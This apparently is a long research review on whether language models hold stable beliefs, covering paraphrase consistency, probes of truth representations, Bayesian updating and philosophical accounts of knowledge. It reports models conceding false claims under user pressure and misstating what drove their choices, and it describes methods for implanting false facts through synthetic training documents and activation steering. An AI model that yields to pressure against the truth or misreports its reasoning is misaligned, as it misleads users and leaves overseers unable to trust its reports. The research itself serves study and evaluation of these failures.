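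Later work treated this as a problem with the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly.

The composer's case is not a pure reversal, because a person has one birthplace but a town may have produced several composers. When the model names a different composer, that composer may also have been born in the town. The model contradicts its earlier answers only when it adds that the original composer was born elsewhere.

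### Translation and answer format

The 2022 multilingual study extended ParaRel to 46 languages. It tested mBERT and XLM-R, two gap-filling models trained on many languages, and found them inconsistent in English and more so in the other 45 languages. The study compared paraphrases within each language, so it didn't test whether a user would get the same answer in English and Finnish. A model could be perfectly consistent within each language and still name a different town in each. These models also predate today's chat systems, so the results are weak evidence about how a current model would answer the composer question in Finnish.

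The answer format can also affect how a model responds. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) cites earlier findings that models behave differently when the same question is open-ended than when it is multiple choice. In multiple choice, a model might favour whichever option comes first. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, checked for this in ten publicly downloadable models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They varied the order of the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable", and no model's accuracy collapsed under any ordering.

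Some tests of format require the answer to change. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes one that slightly rewrites a multiple-choice question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct. A model that still chooses the original answer fails. Repeating an answer is therefore desirable only when the question is still about the same fact.

### Objections from the user

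The last error in the ten-question example comes after a user objects without giving a reason. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested how seven models respond to such objections: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They recorded each model's answer and confidence, told it that the answer was incorrect, and noted whether it kept its answer.

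Pal and colleagues asked whether models that meet an objection stick to confident answers more often than to unconfident ones. They did not treat giving way as a fault in itself, because an objection is some evidence of a mistake, even without reasons, and someone who was guessing ought to take it more seriously than someone who was sure. Their score ranges from +1, if a model sticks to its answers more often with every rise in confidence, to −1, if it does so less often with every rise. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-4o scored 0.84, GPT-4o mini 0.88, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

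One of those sets, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions much like the one about the composer. All four commercial models scored between 0.74 and 0.96 on it. Llama scored −0.89 when Pal and colleagues read its confidence from the probabilities of its tokens, and +0.64 when they estimated confidence by asking repeatedly. Whether Llama's behaviour looks perverse or fairly sensible therefore depends on the measure of confidence, and Pal and colleagues say that no method is generally accepted. All seven models stuck to right answers more often than to wrong ones.

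*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) used stronger pressure than a bare objection to test whether models have anything like core beliefs, which people protect even when they cannot answer an argument against them. The five false statements were that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. After the model rejected a statement, the user pressed the model with appeals to friendship, sceptical arguments about whether a model can know anything, its own earlier concessions, and criticism of the way it argued, none of which was evidence for the statement.

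Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and every one gave way, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026 they tested eight successors. Some of these, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before. They still gave way eventually, usually by conceding that their confidence was only a product of training data, and then that they could not rule out the false statement.

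These results show that such failures occur, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each dialogue five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any run. They also counted suspending judgement as giving way, so a model that says it can no longer be sure fails just as one that asserts "The Earth is flat" does. The paper is inconsistent about whether a dialogue stopped at the first failure or continued for all 20 turns.

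It is also unclear whether a model that gives way is only pretending to agree. One prompt demands that the model drop all caveats and state the falsehood plainly as "our shared ground", and a model may comply as if playing a role. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded answers openly marked as pretence, but they acknowledge that unmarked pretence remains possible. An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models "fall short of human-level cognition". The later version concludes only that the models did not always protect these five claims under this kind of pressure.

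### New evidence and longer conversations

A model should sometimes change its answer during a conversation. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, distinguish information that should change a model's current view from information that should not. To test whether a change is right, researchers need a standard for how much each piece of evidence should change the model's view.

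Pal and colleagues used Bayes' theorem, which states how a probability should change with new evidence. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model assigns a 40 per cent probability to a patient having diabetes, or odds of 2 to 3. It then receives blood measurements to which it assigns three times the probability if the patient has diabetes as if the patient does not. The odds should rise to 6 to 3, or a probability of 67 per cent.

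Pal and colleagues asked each model for the probability that a patient had diabetes, first with some of the patient's measurements and then with all of them. They also asked for the likelihoods and used them to calculate what the second probability should have been. Llama's answers were closest to the calculated ones, with a typical gap of about 24 percentage points. In the example, a gap of that size would mean answering 43 per cent instead of 67, barely responding to the new evidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the gap was about 50 points. These figures come from squared errors, which give extra weight to large gaps. The paper's abstract reports the largest average difference as 30 per cent.

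Part of the gap may come from the likelihoods. It is hard to estimate how probable the measurements are if the patient has diabetes, and a bad estimate would make a sensible second probability look wrong. Another result from the same study avoids this problem because it uses only the models' direct answers and the actual diagnoses. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability given after seeing all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the one given after only some.

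Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, finding that larger models follow the theorem more closely. But they measure correlation, and a model that always updated its beliefs half as much as the theorem requires could still correlate perfectly with it. Both results could be true if larger models are better at telling strong evidence from weak but still update by the wrong amount.

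A conversation can also get longer without adding new evidence. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model's belief stays the same as its context grows. Most such tests use questions with one right answer, which makes it hard to separate inconsistency from lack of ability, because a model may change its answer after working out the right one. They instead use multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. For example, a question might ask which of Salzburg, Linz and Graz is in Austria. No choice is better than another, so a model that picks Linz and later proceeds as if it had picked Graz is being inconsistent, not correcting an error.

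Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models that received it also made more logical errors. The researchers conclude that consistency of belief and surface consistency do not necessarily go together.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the game of twenty questions, in which the model has to choose something secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Its answers can contradict one another, or they can be consistent while the thing it has "in mind" changes. A person playing this game remembers the choice, but unless the model has written its choice down, the text it receives at the next turn does not contain it. A model can therefore stay consistent about a person's birthplace, which its training may have fixed, much more easily than about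 a secret it has supposedly just chosen.

Repetition may make models more consistent. *From Drift to Coherence* asked models for long sequences of answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The models' probabilities fluctuated at first, then stabilized without intervention.

### Stated probabilities and bets

People reveal what they believe by what they do as well as by what they say. Pal and colleagues therefore asked the same seven models to estimate the probabilities of future events from open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and then had them bet on those events at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 70 per cent probability should bet that it will happen if the market's odds imply a probability of 50 per cent.

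The models bet on the side their stated probabilities favoured at most 79 per cent of the time in any condition, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Most of the models could do the calculation, since they bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. Their bets also stayed consistent when Pal and colleagues gave them a different goal for their winnings, and the directions of the new bets correlated at about 85 to 90 per cent with the earlier ones.

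The models saw the market's odds only when they bet, but revising their estimates in response would not explain the result. A model that moved its estimate from 70 per cent towards the market's 50 would have reason to bet less, but no reason to bet against the event.

How much this shows about belief depends on whether the stated probabilities were good measurements of it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which also studies decisions under uncertainty, finds that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of the beliefs that would explain their actions, especially in highly capable models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can act on its beliefs even if they break the rules of probability. Someone might say that rain is 60 per cent likely and dry weather 50 per cent likely, and still take an umbrella because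 she thinks rain is likelier. She would fail a test of whether her probabilities are coherent but pass a test of whether her actions fit her beliefs.

### When the model answers a different question

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether models can distinguish facts, beliefs and knowledge. In some tasks, models must judge whether a claim is true, either when it is stated plainly or after the user has said "I know that..." or "I believe that...". Their accuracy depended on the framing. Some dependence is reasonable, because "know" implies that the claim is true and "believe" does not.

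In another task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent when the belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

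In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim offered a different explanation for these figures, which seem to show that the models cannot keep track of what a user said one sentence earlier. They repeated the task with their ten downloadable models, using 1,000 statements and 18 ways of expressing an attitude. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". It reversed with "I seriously doubt", and the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

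Nguyen and Salim then looked at the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. In about 43 per cent of a sample, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true, which they had not been asked to do. On false claims, answers that followed such checks were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim instructed the models not to check facts. This raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over four expressions such as "I believe" and "I am certain". Instructing the models to check facts lowered it to 37 per cent.

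So the models could often do the task but had answered "Do I believe that X?" as if it were "Is X true?". "No" is the correct answer to the second question, and it matches what the same model would say if asked about X directly. The test counts it as an error about the user's belief, but the model is consistent about the fact. Misreading does not explain every error, since almost a fifth of the answers on false claims were still wrong under the best instruction. Nguyen and Salim did not test GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 or any closed model, so the explanation may not apply to the most striking figures.

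People can also misread the task. The science news service Scimex reported that the models "failed to correct the false belief", but models lose marks on the test for correcting the belief instead of acknowledging it.

The same thing could happen with the composer if one of the ten questions asked where he "came from", since a wrong answer might name the town where he grew up. Before counting two answers as inconsistent, researchers need to establish that both answered the same question.

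### Newer models, and people

Language models are probably much more consistent on clear questions with settled answers than they were in 2021, when Elazar and colleagues used ParaRel and found inconsistency in every model they tested. The OpenAI and Anthropic models of 2026 rarely contradict themselves on the questions that Graham and colleagues asked. The two tests are too different to calculate a rate of improvement, and part of the gain must come from greater accuracy. Models have also become better at resisting pressure, at least on the claims that Sokol and colleagues tried. The betting and diabetes results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

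Not everyone agrees that newer models are more coherent. In a 2026 paper that Graham and colleagues discuss, Hägele and others divide a model's errors into systematic and random ones and find that the random share grows as models get larger and reason for longer. But this share can grow even as the number of random errors falls. If an old model made 40 errors, 10 of them random, and its successor makes 10, 5 of them random, the random share has risen from 25 to 50 per cent while the number of random errors has halved. Graham and colleagues applied more conventional measures to the same data, and most of these measures showed consistency improving.

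Further training can also undo consistency. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained on one narrow kind of text, such as computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while the version trained on flawed code gave five incompatible identities. Across all 175 questions, narrow training raised average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85. The answers from the worst of these models varied almost as much as those in the ten-question example. Mixing ordinary text into the training data restored consistency in the versions where Graham and colleagues tried it, but they ran only a few trials.

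It is much harder to say how people would do. Sokol and colleagues did not test people with their 20 turns of pressure, and they note that people also go along with someone in conversation without giving up their beliefs. Pal and colleagues compare their models with Bayes' theorem, which people do not follow exactly either. Psychologists have found that people tend to neglect base rates and revise their beliefs too little.

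The closest comparison between models and people is in how they judge probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge the same events repeatedly and checked whether their answers obeyed the rules of probability, for example that the probabilities of rain and of no rain add up to one. The models often broke the rules, in the same systematic ways as people. Their repeated judgements also varied most for events of middling probability and least for events they considered almost certain or almost impossible, as psychologists also find in people.

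## Is there one stable state behind the varying answers?

A model might retain a fact and still sometimes fail to state it. The three wrong answers in the ten-question example would then be like slips of the tongue, because something in the model would represent the right town all ten times but would not determine the answer in three of the contexts. Alternatively, the model might represent the right town in only some contexts. It would then be unclear what "knows" refers to when someone says that the model knows the birthplace.

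Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to models. A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or pass by exploiting superficial patterns. Answers alone are uncertain evidence of what a model retains, so researchers have also examined models' internal workings.

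The same weights produce both right and wrong answers, but the network's activity varies with the context. The question is whether that activity includes a representation of the right town in every context, and whether the model uses that representation to answer.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token, and the next layer revises these lists. The numbers are called activations. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier separate from the model, to read a piece of information from the activations.

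To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements known to be true or false. They run each statement through the model and record the activations, which are numbers, at one layer. They usually use the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They then train the probe to predict "true" or "false" from these numbers alone. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "true". If each statement had only two numbers, we could plot the statements as points on a page, and the probe would be a straight line separating the true ones from the false ones. Researchers test the probe on new statements and often report the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

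A probe can score perfectly without detecting truth. Researchers have to use statements whose truth is settled, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a probe may detect one of those properties instead.

The model also might not use the information that the probe reads. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand does not use that information to move. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar, in which a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, it got worse at choosing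 the right verb, so it had been using that information.

Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, tried something similar with truth. They asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true while shifting its activations in the direction their probe associated with falsehood. If a model's answers get systematically worse after such a shift, it was probably using the altered representation to judge truth.

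Such a result covers only one use of a belief. Someone who believes that umbrellas keep people dry will say so if asked, but will also take one out in the rain. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model which item to take on a rainy day, then pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the representation guides its advice. These tests are harder to design than tests of grammar, because a belief's effects depend on what else the model is doing. True beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform people or deceive them, but it would produce different text in each case.

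### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires that the probe's readings are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires that the readings roughly obey logic, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity requires that one way of reading the activations works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires that the model relies on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces text.

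Coherence applies most directly to the ten-question example, because one of the wrong answers follows a rewording. The criteria are less useful for judging the answer that the model withdraws after an objection. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one point in a conversation should relate to its beliefs later.

Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that many theories of belief do not require an internal representation. They look for one in models because behaviour is a poorer guide to belief in models than in people. We can find out what someone thinks likely by offering her a dollar if she is right, but a model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. If a model tracked truth with different mechanisms for different subjects, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

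Early probes did not meet these criteria well. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* explains that probes are appealing because models often state falsehoods with great conviction, and one remedy would be to read their beliefs directly from their internal states. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that did this with high accuracy, but on statements that included no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that merely detected whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would fail in much the same way, because it would call both the sentence and its negation true and be right half the time.

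Burns and colleagues had trained probes without labeling statements as true or false, relying mainly on the requirement that a probe classify a statement and its negation oppositely. Levinstein and Herrmann found these probes fragile too. Many properties other than truth satisfy that requirement. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they do not believe its negation.

A probe may fail even when the model has a belief, because it may test for the wrong thing. But Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction could differ between positive and negative statements about the same subject, such as cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, the idea that a model represents truth in the same way across different kinds of sentence. The model may have a separate representation for each kind, or a common one that simple probes miss.

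More recent results are better. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria, using linear probes on the activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, because their activations strongly distinguished true from false, and on use, because shifting activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism.

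The finding on uniformity suggests that part of the earlier problem came from narrow training data. The modest result for coherence matters more here, because a representation can separate true statements from false ones and influence the output, yet still change when the wording changes.

### Rewording the question

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined five kinds of model, with up to nine billion weights, after further training on wrong answers. On the original questions, a linear probe separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases of a separate set of 106 questions, the same probe scored between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing.

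Some of these paraphrases replaced only individual words, some changed the sentence structure, and some came from translating the question into another language and back. All three kinds impaired the direction about equally, so it seems to have depended on details that even light rewording removes. But unlike ordinary models, these models had been trained to give wrong answers, so the direction may reflect what they learned in that training rather than how they represent facts they already had.

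*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested four families of model for the same weakness, using statements increasingly unlike the models' training text. It compared a linear probe, a small neural-network probe, and a method based on the model's own output probabilities. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance". If that is right, a model could represent the composer's birthplace correctly when the question resembles a sentence from a biography, but fail to do so when the question is worded unusually. The wrong answer would then reflect the model's internal state rather than a slip in expressing it.

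In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied how models represent other people's beliefs, such as those of characters in a story. These representations were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but targeted changes to the activations corrected some of the models' wrong conclusions. Tracking a character's belief is a different task from retaining a fact, so this is at most an analogy for the composer example. It does show that a small internal change can be enough to correct a model's wrong answer.

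### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model encodes but fails to express. They measured knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

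The scores can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating each answer, or from a probe that reads its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the outputs.

One of Gekhman and colleagues' questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, and its output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs. When the researchers instead asked the model whether each answer was true, the probability of "True" was higher for the correct answer in five pairs. The probe ranked the correct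 answer higher in all eight.

They repeated this on three models with seven to nine billion weights, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and randomly sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best score based on outputs, though the gap varied from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the right answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the list.

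The probe had not learned these answers itself, because it was trained on questions about other facts. Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison fits because the probe reads the activations after the model has processed the question together with a candidate answer. So the probe tests something like recognition, while answering a user's open question requires recall.

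"Perfect" knowledge in this sense also doesn't require the probe to rate a correct answer as more likely right than wrong. In the Volvo case, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 of being correct and "Volvo" only 0.08, but it ranked both above the wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Gekhman and colleagues used that information themselves by letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers, which raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

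Their definition of knowledge covers every paraphrase of a question, but to save computation they tested only one wording of each. The results are therefore better evidence about errors from random sampling than about errors from a change of context. The results support the idea that a model can encode the right town while naming another, but they do not show that it would still encode the right town if the question were reworded or reversed.

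### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models new, false facts and examined how widely these took hold. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. The researchers either stated the claim in the model's instructions, edited the weights directly, or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that presupposed the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

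A person who believed the claim about cakes would use it in many situations. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked models to write code for an oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on the invented documents usually used the claim in these tasks and defended it in argument. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions also used it, but often gave it up when challenged. Direct editing worked poorly throughout.

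Models trained on false claims accepted some of them in one context but not in another. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is not obvious which response expressed the model's real belief. The researchers produced this conflict by training the model on claims that contradicted what it had already learned, but ordinary training text contains conflicting claims too. A model might retain two birthplaces for a composer because his biographers disagree.

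Slocum and colleagues also used probes, including one trained on general knowledge. It classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the claims were wildly implausible. It did so even for models that were given the claims only in their instructions, which were the models that tended to abandon the claims. So a few paragraphs of context can reverse a probe's classifications, and the new classifications may not last through an argument. This makes it hard to treat the probe as detecting a permanent record behind the answers.

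A stricter probe, trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, succeeded with most of the claims. It failed with the most plausible ones, such as invented events set after the model's training text ends. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference in representation doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. The invented documents used an unusual number of words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected that.

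The Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026) is another way to look for disbelief. It estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the model's output and translates that activity into words, including words the model never writes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used it to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced inside Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model. When the instructions contained a false claim, these words surfaced well above their usual level in the unmodified model, but not in a model trained on documents supporting the claim.

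Sutradhar and Roger then trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its instructions. Using the lens, they found no sign that the model registered these claims as false. Yet under pressure the model abandoned them more readily than models trained on documents about one particular claim. So even when a model shows no detectable sign of disbelieving a claim, it can still fail to hold that claim firmly.

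The lens could help explain the last error in the ten-question example. If it showed "false" while the model named a new town after the user's objection, that would suggest that the model was going along with the user against its own earlier view. It would be weaker evidence that one representation of the right town had persisted through all ten questions because, as Gekhman and colleagues observe, knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing which answer is right.

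### Stated reasons and actual choices

Researchers can also look for a stable state in patterns of behaviour, without examining activations. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that had mattered most. They tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning.

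Freedman and Toni used one set of each model's choices to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. An attribute contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options' ratings on it. If efficacy has a weight of 0.8, and drug A is rated two steps higher than drug B (high versus low), efficacy contributes 1.6 in favour of A. Adding up the contributions gives a predicted choice, and the attribute that most supports that choice counts as its driver.

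These formulas predicted the models' choices in new cases 80.4 per cent of the time. The attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Part of the mismatch comes from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally. In those cases, the named attribute differed from the driver 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when one attribute was clearly ahead. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they were not naming attributes at random.

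In 314 cases where the attribute that the formulas identified as driving a model's choice differed from the one the model named, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one of the two and asked again. Removing the attribute identified by the formulas changed the choice 59 per cent of the time, but removing the one the model named changed it only 36 per cent. The formulas were therefore often a better guide to what influenced a model than its own explanation.

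The priorities were not fixed, however. Two choices on the same problem agreed 73 per cent of the time when the order of the attributes or options changed, or when the model answered again. Freedman and Toni attribute to the model only a weak kind of belief, limited to decisions like these. They take the idea from Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that believing a claim depends on stable patterns of behaviour, not on internal structure.

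The study shows that a model can have a stable tendency that it reports inaccurately, though the choices were artificial and concerned priorities among drug attributes rather than beliefs about a birthplace. If a model can misreport beliefs in the same way, asking the model in the ten-question example which answer it really believed might not settle the question.

### One state, several states, or a disposition

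Suppose researchers could follow the composer's birthplace through all ten questions and alter the model's activity each time. If a single state lies behind the answers, they should find the right town represented in every context, and changing that representation should change each of the model's correct answers. The wrong answers would come from interference before the model responds. Hidden knowledge makes this plausible for some errors, and Mendozza and Søgaard's success in steering models makes it plausible that a representation of truth could affect answers across many contexts.

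If the model instead has several partly independent states, an intervention that changes its answer to "Where was he born?" might not change its answer to "Which composer was born there?" The gravity case, the reversal curse, and the finding that positive and negative statements can have different directions for truth are all consistent with this.

The model might also tend to name the right town without any single representation underlying that tendency. Many small contributions could combine to produce the same answer, and the combination could differ from one wording to another. A probe trained on one wording would then fail on another, as some did. But a probe that had picked up the wrong feature would fail too, so we cannot tell from the paraphrase results which explanation is right.

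A model may have one stable state behind its answers for some facts but not for others. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims could become indistinguishable from what a model already knew, while claims that contradicted basic science remained separate and were easier to dislodge. A capital city that appears in thousands of training documents may likewise have a more unified representation than the birthplace of a minor composer.

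How much this matters for "knows" depends on what belief is. Representationalists need to find at least one stored state that guides the model's answers. If they find several, they have to decide whether the model believes the fact or only has parts that do. Dispositionalists don't need a single stored state, but they have to decide whether the model's tendency to give the right town extends to enough situations, and no probe can determine how many are enough.

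## Do wrong answers in some contexts rule out knowledge?

### The argument from inconsistency

The argument that inconsistent models know nothing, or know things only in a special sense, goes as follows:

1. Anyone who knows a fact gives right answers about it when the context changes in ordinary ways.
2. The model does not give right answers about the composer's birthplace when the context changes in ordinary ways.
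3. So the model does not know where he was born, in the sense that "know" has in step 1.
4. But people speak truly when they say that the model knows where he was born.
5. So "know" has a different sense when they say this of the model.

Someone can accept step 3 without accepting step 5, which also depends on step 4. Anyone convinced by the first three steps has reason to doubt step 4, because it may be convenient to say that the model knows the birthplace even if it doesn't.

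The argument works only if Step 1 is part of what "know" means, rather than a generalisation about people. Nearly everyone who knows her own name can say it aloud, but someone who has lost her voice still knows her name. Similarly, people who know someone's birthplace can nearly always answer when the question is reworded, but it may be possible to know the birthplace without being able to do this.

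Three errors in contexts that the model met only once are weak evidence for step 2. Current models also rarely vary their answers to short, clear factual questions, so step 2 is true of fewer facts than it was a few years ago.

The argument also leaves open what a right answer has to express. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists usually treat knowing who or what as a kind of knowing that something is so. Knowing where the composer was born would then mean knowing of a particular town that he was born there, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

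### Five definitions adapted to models

Fierro and colleagues restate five philosophical accounts of knowledge for language models. Most of these accounts build on belief, which the paper defines as high confidence in a claim relative to its rivals. The comparison matters because a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. To believe that the composer was born in a certain town, it must give that town a higher probability than others.

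The strictest definition comes from Crispin Sartwell, who holds that knowledge is simply true belief but that a belief has to belong to a coherent system. In the adapted version, a model knows a claim p if p is true and the model meets three conditions:

- it believes p;
- it believes every q that p implies;
- it believes nothing that implies that p is false.

Fierro and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B, a small downloadable model, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. They turned off random sampling. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The two answers about eggs together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model does not know that they are.

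Few people would meet either condition. A biology teacher might tell a class that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with exceptions, and still know that platypuses do. The second condition is even harder to meet, because someone who knows the rules of chess would have to believe everything that follows from them, including the correct answer to whether White can always force a win. Since nobody meets that condition, a model's failure to meet it cannot distinguish models from people.

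A looser definition, based on J. L. Austin, counts a belief as knowledge if it helps the believer make correct and relevant predictions. The model has to believe the claim and most of its relevant consequences, and Fierro and colleagues suggest 0.95 as a possible probability threshold. Llama meets this definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

Under the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, Fierro and colleagues take justification to mean that the model's inference is partly interpretable, either because the model can produce a rationale or because researchers can trace the answer to a source in its training text. When they prompted Llama for a step-by-step explanation, its output mentioned fur and milk and described egg-laying as unusual in mammals, and they accepted this as a justification.

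This adaptation may change the sense of "know". A person's justification is normally a reason she has. Researchers who trace a model's answer to a good encyclopedia gain a reason to trust the answer, but the model may have had no reason for giving it. A rationale the model writes may not show that it had one, since Freedman and Toni found that models often misreport what drove their choices.

Linda Zagzebski's definition requires that a belief arise from intellectual virtue, which includes aiming at the truth. Applied to models, it requires that only truthfulness motivate the belief. Fierro and colleagues consider it an open question how to test for this. One suggestion is to look inside the network for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it.

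The last definition treats knowledge as basic, so it cannot be analysed into belief and other parts. In the adapted version, a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", but nobody has found such a component in an ordinary language model. On the loosest reading, a model knows whatever it says, so the model in the ten-question example would know four different birthplaces. Fierro and colleagues recommend against this definition. They associate it with Timothy Williamson, but he holds that knowledge requires truth, so the loose reading is not his view.

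### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated statements of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

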